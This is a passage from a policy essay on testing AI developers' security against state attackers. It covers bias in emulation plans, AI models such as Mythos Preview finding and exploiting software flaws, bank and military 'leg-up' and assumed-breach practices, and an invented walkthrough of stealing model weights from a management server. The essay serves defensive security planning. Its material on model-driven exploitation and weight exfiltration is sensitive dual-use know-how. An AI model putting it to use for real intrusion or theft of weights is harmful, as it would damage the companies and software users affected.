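Emulation plans and captured tools are both biased toward careless operations, because both come mostly from operations that somebody caught. Suppose a group runs 50 careful operations and 50 careless ones, and defenders discover 2 of the careful ones and 25 of the careless ones. Then 25 of the 27 discovered operations are careless, and a plan based on them will make the group look much clumsier than it is.

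The reports also arrive late. APT3 had been using an NSA backdoor since March 2016, but Symantec didn't reveal this until 2019, so MITRE's 2018 plan for the group can't have covered it.

APT29 is an even clearer case. In MITRE's emulation, the attack began when a user opened a malicious file. By the time MITRE published the results in April 2020, the group had begun spreading hidden code through SolarWinds's software updates. The US government later blamed that campaign on Russia's SVR, which it identified as APT29. The campaign also breached FireEye, which made one of the 21 products in the evaluation.

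But FireEye also caught the hackers, after someone registered a new phone to log in as one of its employees. Its staff didn't need to know about the SolarWinds route to find that suspicious. The best argument for emulation is that a group that gets in by an unknown route may still do familiar things afterwards. The argument is weaker for attackers whose later steps are also new, and few of them appear in the public record because defenders seldom catch them.

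### Can AI supply exploits that nobody minds losing?

No foreign operation depends on an exploit that a model finds for a test, and if the model writes the code from scratch, the code shares nothing with an agency's tools. The testers can tell the software's maker about the flaw afterwards, so the company can fix it without the agency giving up anything it was already using. These exploits also avoid the bias towards old methods, since a rival with a similar model could soon find the same flaws.

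There is strong evidence from 2026 that AI can find unknown flaws in many kinds of software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and write an exploit that gave an outsider full control, with no human help after the first request. A thousand searches of OpenBSD, another operating system, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, though the most serious one only let an attacker crash machines. The model also found flaws in products whose source code isn't public, including phone firmware.

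It had more trouble with two barriers that matter a great deal to AI developers. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but couldn't turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines separate. It did much better when the attacker already had access to a Linux system, chaining flaws into nearly a dozen working exploits, most of which gave an ordinary user full control. These results date from April, and Anthropic had a newer Mythos model by June, so testers should treat them as a minimum.

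Government testers have already started working with these models. Finley reports that the tests in which Mythos found flaws in sensitive government systems took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. No one has publicly reported a government team using a newly found exploit to break into an AI developer.

Testers also have a choice of models. In a letter that Finley quotes, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the US government that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Having alternatives would help a team testing Anthropic, which should prepare its attack with another developer's model or one run on its own machines. If the team used Anthropic's service, Anthropic's staff might be able to read about the attack in their logs.

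Even so, losing a new exploit could seriously harm other users of the flawed software, though the agency would lose little. Anthropic's policy gives makers up to 135 days before it publishes details, and in April makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. If a foreign spy on the company's network copied the exploit during the test, it would work against everyone else who used the software until a patch arrived. The testers can reduce this risk by choosing flaws in the company's own software or by testing just before a patch is released.

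The new flaw might also be one that an agency already uses. A commercial tester who reported it would unknowingly end the agency's access. The agency could ask to see findings first, but any request to delay a report would suggest that it had the flaw. If a government team runs the test, it may find a flaw valuable enough to keep. If the agency sends that flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and decides to keep it, the company is left with a flaw that its testers found but won't explain. The agency and the company should agree before the test that the testers will report every new flaw they use.

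## Can a capability count in a test without being used?

An agency can count a capability in a test without using it if someone gives the testers the access it would have provided. For example, if NSA could break into a particular server, the company can give the testers control of that server and see how far they get. Banks and armed forces already test in similar ways, mostly to save time or prevent damage. This tests what happens after a barrier fails, but the company has to trust the agency's judgement that the barrier would fail, and the choice of server is a clue to what the agency can do.

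### Starting inside, leg-ups and note cards

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start inside the network, usually with an employee's login or control of one computer, and nobody has to explain how they got there. This lets them spend their time where defences are often weakest. In 2023 DOT&E judged most of the commands it assessed to have effective outer defences, but found that they often struggled with attackers already inside.

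Bank testers start outside and get help only if they are stuck. The European Commission's rules call this help a leg-up and define it as assistance or information that lets testers continue an attack "where they are not able to advance on their own" and have no other reasonable alternative, including when time or resources have run short. A leg-up might be a login, a diagram of the network or a laptop already connected to it.

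The control team, a small group of bank staff who know about the test, and the financial authority that oversees it must both agree to a leg-up. Before the attack starts, they approve a plan that includes the likely leg-ups, which the control team then provides when the testers need them. The control team and the authority's test managers must also approve any new or altered leg-up.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) says testers may get stuck because they run out of time or don't know enough about the business, or because the bank "has been successful in protecting itself". Only the last reason is good news for the bank, so readers of the results need to know where the testers had help. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) therefore tells testers to record every leg-up. In November 2025 the ECB adopted the TIBER-EU framework for the tests that significant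 banks must undergo at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

In military exercises, a controller can announce the effect of an attack instead of carrying it out. A real attack could ruin the rest of the exercise, as Pullen and Ruth (2018) point out, so the controller hands someone a note card saying, for example, that a supply database is now unreliable. Jennifer McArdle, quoted by the American Foreign Policy Council, describes this practice, known as white carding, as "the literal use of a note card intended to represent cyber friction". According to the Council, network defenders at Red Flag, the US Air Force's main combat exercise, often work in a separate building, and controllers later use cards to add the results to the flying.

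Because a card relies on judgement, the Pentagon has sometimes measured an effect before announcing it. In 2014 DOT&E and its partners studied attacks on command and intelligence systems in a test environment to decide which effects to introduce in exercises. By 2023 DOT&E had tools that could safely reproduce the effects of some radio attacks in aircraft during flight.

Testers can also avoid using the live network. The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) covers wargames in which an opposing team describes its attacks instead of carrying them out.

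### Adding a cell that knows the secrets

With one added step, these practices could hide a secret method, although nobody designed them for that purpose. A small group with access to the relevant compartments would study the company's network diagrams, hardware lists and settings, and judge which barriers between the outside world and the weights a secret capability would defeat. The control team would then give an ordinary red team the access that the capability would have provided, and the red team would continue the test without learning how anyone could have obtained it.

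The Pentagon has long allowed a cooperative examination of a system to replace the attackers' own reconnaissance when necessary, as in DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014).

The bank rules would also provide good cover. The ECB wants the plan to state what each leg-up consists of, who grants it and by when. The cell could list its entry alongside help for testers who might just run out of time, and the control team wouldn't need to know which was which.

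Banerjee and Aarne propose part of this for AI developers. Private machine-learning teams would "assume various levels of access" before trying to tamper with a model, but no cell would use secret knowledge to choose that access. Nevo would also assume a breach by giving some testers an insider's credentials, but otherwise wants agencies to actually use their secret methods. Having a cell choose the access would therefore apply existing bank and military practice to AI developers, and no agency is publicly known to have tried it.

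### One management server, worked through

In this invented case, the company keeps its weights on storage servers in a separate part of the network. Administrators maintain those servers from a few management servers.

1. The cell concludes that a secret capability would take over a management server, and puts the chance at 70 per cent. Only the cell's own files record which capability it has in mind.
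2. The cell gives the control team a list of six leg-ups, each with a deadline. One is full control of management server 4, if the testers haven't got that far by the end of week 5.
3. The testers start with an employee's login and get stuck at a second identity check. When the deadline passes, the control team installs the testers' ordinary remote-control software on server 4 during routine maintenance.
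4. In week 6 the testers find a storage password in an old script. At the end of week 7 they start copying a one-terabyte dummy file.
5. An alert about outgoing data goes off almost immediately. An analyst reads it nine hours later, and the security team cuts the connection two hours after that.

The company limits traffic out of this part of the network to 10 megabits a second, so the testers have only about 5 per cent of the file when they lose the connection. Copying the whole file would have taken more than nine days.

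The company has stopped the theft, but it failed to notice the testers for almost two weeks after they got control of server 4. It also learns that the theft would have succeeded without the traffic limit, because at one gigabit a second the testers would have had the whole file in a little over two hours, long before the analyst read the alert. The company can remove the password from the script, watch the management servers more closely and get someone to read alerts at night without knowing how a state would break into server 4.

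A report on such a test should give detection and prevention as separate results. In an exercise described in WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), multifactor authentication kept the red team out of a key system, but the organisation never detected the team's wider activity, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. An organisation that reported only the successful prevention would be hiding the more worrying failure to detect the team.

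Cutting one connection may not remove the testers. In many of its 2014 assessments, DOT&E found that defenders reacted too slowly to stop a capable attacker from moving to another foothold. The control team could check this by letting the testers resume after the company catches them. The European Commission's rules allow this in bank tests as a last resort, under the name "catch-and-release".

The case skips the takeover of server 4, which might set off an alarm in a real attack, so the test may make the company look weaker than it is. But the testers then use ordinary software where a state might have an implant that the company's sensors can't detect, which makes the company look stronger than it is. The cell can partly correct for the missing implant. If the cell thinks a state could blind a particular sensor, the control team can withhold that sensor's alerts from the defenders during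 the test, much as a military controller announces an effect.

### How much does the starting point reveal?

If the cell grants access only where it has a real capability, anyone who sees the list of grants learns what the agency can break. The obvious remedy is to add decoy grants with no capability behind them.

Suppose the company's network has ten kinds of component, and the agency can break two of them. With two decoys on the list, a reader who knows the rule has a one-in-two chance of picking a component the agency can break. With four decoys, the chance falls to one in three. If the cell grants access to all ten, the reader can't tell from the list which two the agency can break. But the company then doesn't need the cell, because it could have run the same ten tests itself.

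If the cell always lists every component it can break, a foreign service can also infer that the unlisted ones resist NSA, and might buy them for its own networks. To prevent this, the cell would sometimes have to leave out a component it could break, which would weaken the test. The company therefore can't assume that an unlisted component is safe.

Decoys become much less effective over repeated tests if the cell changes them each time. If it chose two at random for each of Nevo's quarterly exercises from the eight components it can't break, each of those eight would have a 1-in-256 chance of appearing in all four tests. After a year, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that the two components it can break were the only ones on every list. The cell should keep the same decoys from test to test, even though this means testing the same places again.

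It would also have to keep a grant on the list after the capability behind it stopped working. If control of a firewall disappeared from the list a month after the maker patched it, engineers could search the patch for the flaw NSA had been using.

A vaguer grant reveals less about the capability behind it. If the secret flaw is in a firewall, the cell can give the testers a computer behind the firewall, which an attacker might also have reached with a stolen password or through a careless supplier. The testers then bypass any alarm the firewall would have raised, but this seems an acceptable limitation for most capabilities. Combined with a few fixed decoys, this kind of grant would probably protect a flaw in a common product fairly well. A rare method is harder to disguise. If the control team gives the testers an encryption key that has never left one sealed device, there are few explanations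 for how an attacker could have got it.

The design creates another secret, because the cell's files would contain detailed plans of an AI developer's defences and a list of NSA capabilities that work against them. After the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 leaks, a company might reasonably ask how the agency would protect those files. The company could insist that the cell work on company premises and take away only its conclusions, though the agency might not want to bring its own secrets there.

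### Can anyone check the cell's judgement?

The company can check everything that happens after the grant, because it happens on the company's own network, but it can't check whether the secret capability would have worked. The agency has reasons to mislead the company about this. It could leave a barrier off the list to keep a flaw secret, or falsely claim that it can defeat a barrier because it wants a bigger budget or wants the company to spend more on security.

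The cell may also make an honest mistake. DOT&E wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon developed most of its offensive cyber capabilities without formal operational testing. It warned that they might not work as needed, or that commanders might be unsure how far their effects would reach and how long they would last. That warning covers military tools, and NSA may test its own more thoroughly. A capability that has worked against similar equipment abroad deserves more trust than one that exists only in a laboratory.

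An independent panel, perhaps drawn from a national laboratory or another agency, could help if its members were cleared for the same compartments as the cell. Bank tests have a weaker version of this. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to use test managers who aren't supervising the same bank during the test, unless a shortage of staff or expertise prevents it. The panel could ask how the cell reached each judgement and whether it had considered the company's actual settings. To find out what the cell had left off the list, the panel would need to see the agency's wider stock of capabilities, which the agency would probably resist more than any other part of the design.

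The panel could do more if it also had results from replicas. The cell would write down its estimates before a laboratory tried the capabilities on the replicas, and the panel would compare them with the results. Suppose the cell gave a 90 per cent chance of success in each of 20 cases, spread over several companies, and the capability worked in 12. Without naming any capability, the panel could tell the companies that when the cell gave a 90 per cent chance, the capability worked about 60 per cent of the time. With only 20 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the panel would have good evidence that the cell was overconfident, but only a rough idea by how much.

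Replica trials are the best of these remedies for software, but they help less with a method that depends on the company's own staff or building.

Whatever evidence it has, the cell should give probabilities instead of verdicts, because verdicts can mislead when there are several barriers. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers and the cell thinks each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success. If it reports anything above 50 per cent as "defeated", the company will conclude that the attacker gets through, but the chance of that is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Now suppose the attacker has three separate routes, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. The cell would report that all three hold, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 78 per cent. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which the cell can judge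 better than the company.

A precise probability can give away information, since a reader could infer from a figure of 98 per cent that the agency has done this before. RAND's five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, would be precise enough for most purposes. The testers should receive the access every time, even if the chance of gaining it is only 30 per cent. If the control team rolled dice to decide, most of those tests would end at the barrier, and the testers would learn nothing about what lies behind it.

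### Using the real capability under tight control

A second compartmented option is to let a briefed team use the real capability on the company's network and strictly limit who can see the evidence. Nevo's live exercises would come close to this. The agency would use separate servers, take custody of the logs, and let only two or three people at the company know about the test.

The European Commission's rules for testing banks provide some ways to keep information secret. Only people who need to know may have information about a test, and the control team must consult the test managers before involving any of the defenders. If someone notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the managers must approve. They can also ask for sensitive information to be left out of the final reports. But these rules protect the bank and the realism of the test. They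 assume that the defenders will eventually see what the testers did and review it with them, which an agency with a secret exploit would want to avoid.

| | Ordinary assumed breach | Grant from a briefed cell | Real use under tight control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the starting point? | The company or its testers | People who know the agency's capabilities | The briefed team |
| Would the capability work here? | Not tested | The cell's estimate, perhaps with replica results | One live trial |
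| Would defenders notice the break-in? | Not tested | Not tested | Tested, if they can see their normal logs |
| Would they notice what follows? | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| What might the agency lose? | Nothing | A hint about where a flaw lies | The capability, and operations that share it |

Using an exploit in a test mainly adds information about whether the defenders notice the break-in itself. To avoid the risk of losing the exploit, the agency could remove the evidence from the logs before the security team can read it, but then the test would no longer show whether the team would have noticed. The agency could instead let the logs flow normally and collect them as soon as the test ended, but an analyst who had spotted something would already have started to investigate.

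The management server example shows how much the extra information helps. The cell put the capability's chance of working at 70 per cent. Suppose the company, after its test, estimates that an attacker who controls the server has a 30 per cent chance of getting the weights out. Nobody knows how likely the break-in is to go unnoticed, but the cell thinks the chance is between 50 and 90 per cent. If noticing the break-in always stops the attack, the overall chance of theft is between 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3, or roughly 11 to 19 per cent.

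One live use of the capability would narrow that range very little, because a single unnoticed break-in is quite likely at either end of the range. But if the company used what it learned from the grant to cut the last figure from 30 per cent to 5, the overall chance would fall to about 3 per cent or less. The grant is clearly the better choice here, and it lets the agency keep its capability.

The comparison changes when the secret capability defeats the last barrier. If the cell believes it can extract the weights' decryption key from a key-storage module, granting the testers that key gives them most of what they came for. They can still test whether the company would stop an encrypted file from leaving, but almost everything else depends on whether the capability works and whether anyone would notice. A trial on a replica can show whether it works. Only live use can show whether anyone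 would notice, and that would risk one of the agency's most valuable capabilities on a company with every reason to watch the device closely. The company would usually do better to assume that the module can fail and require a second key from a different maker's device.
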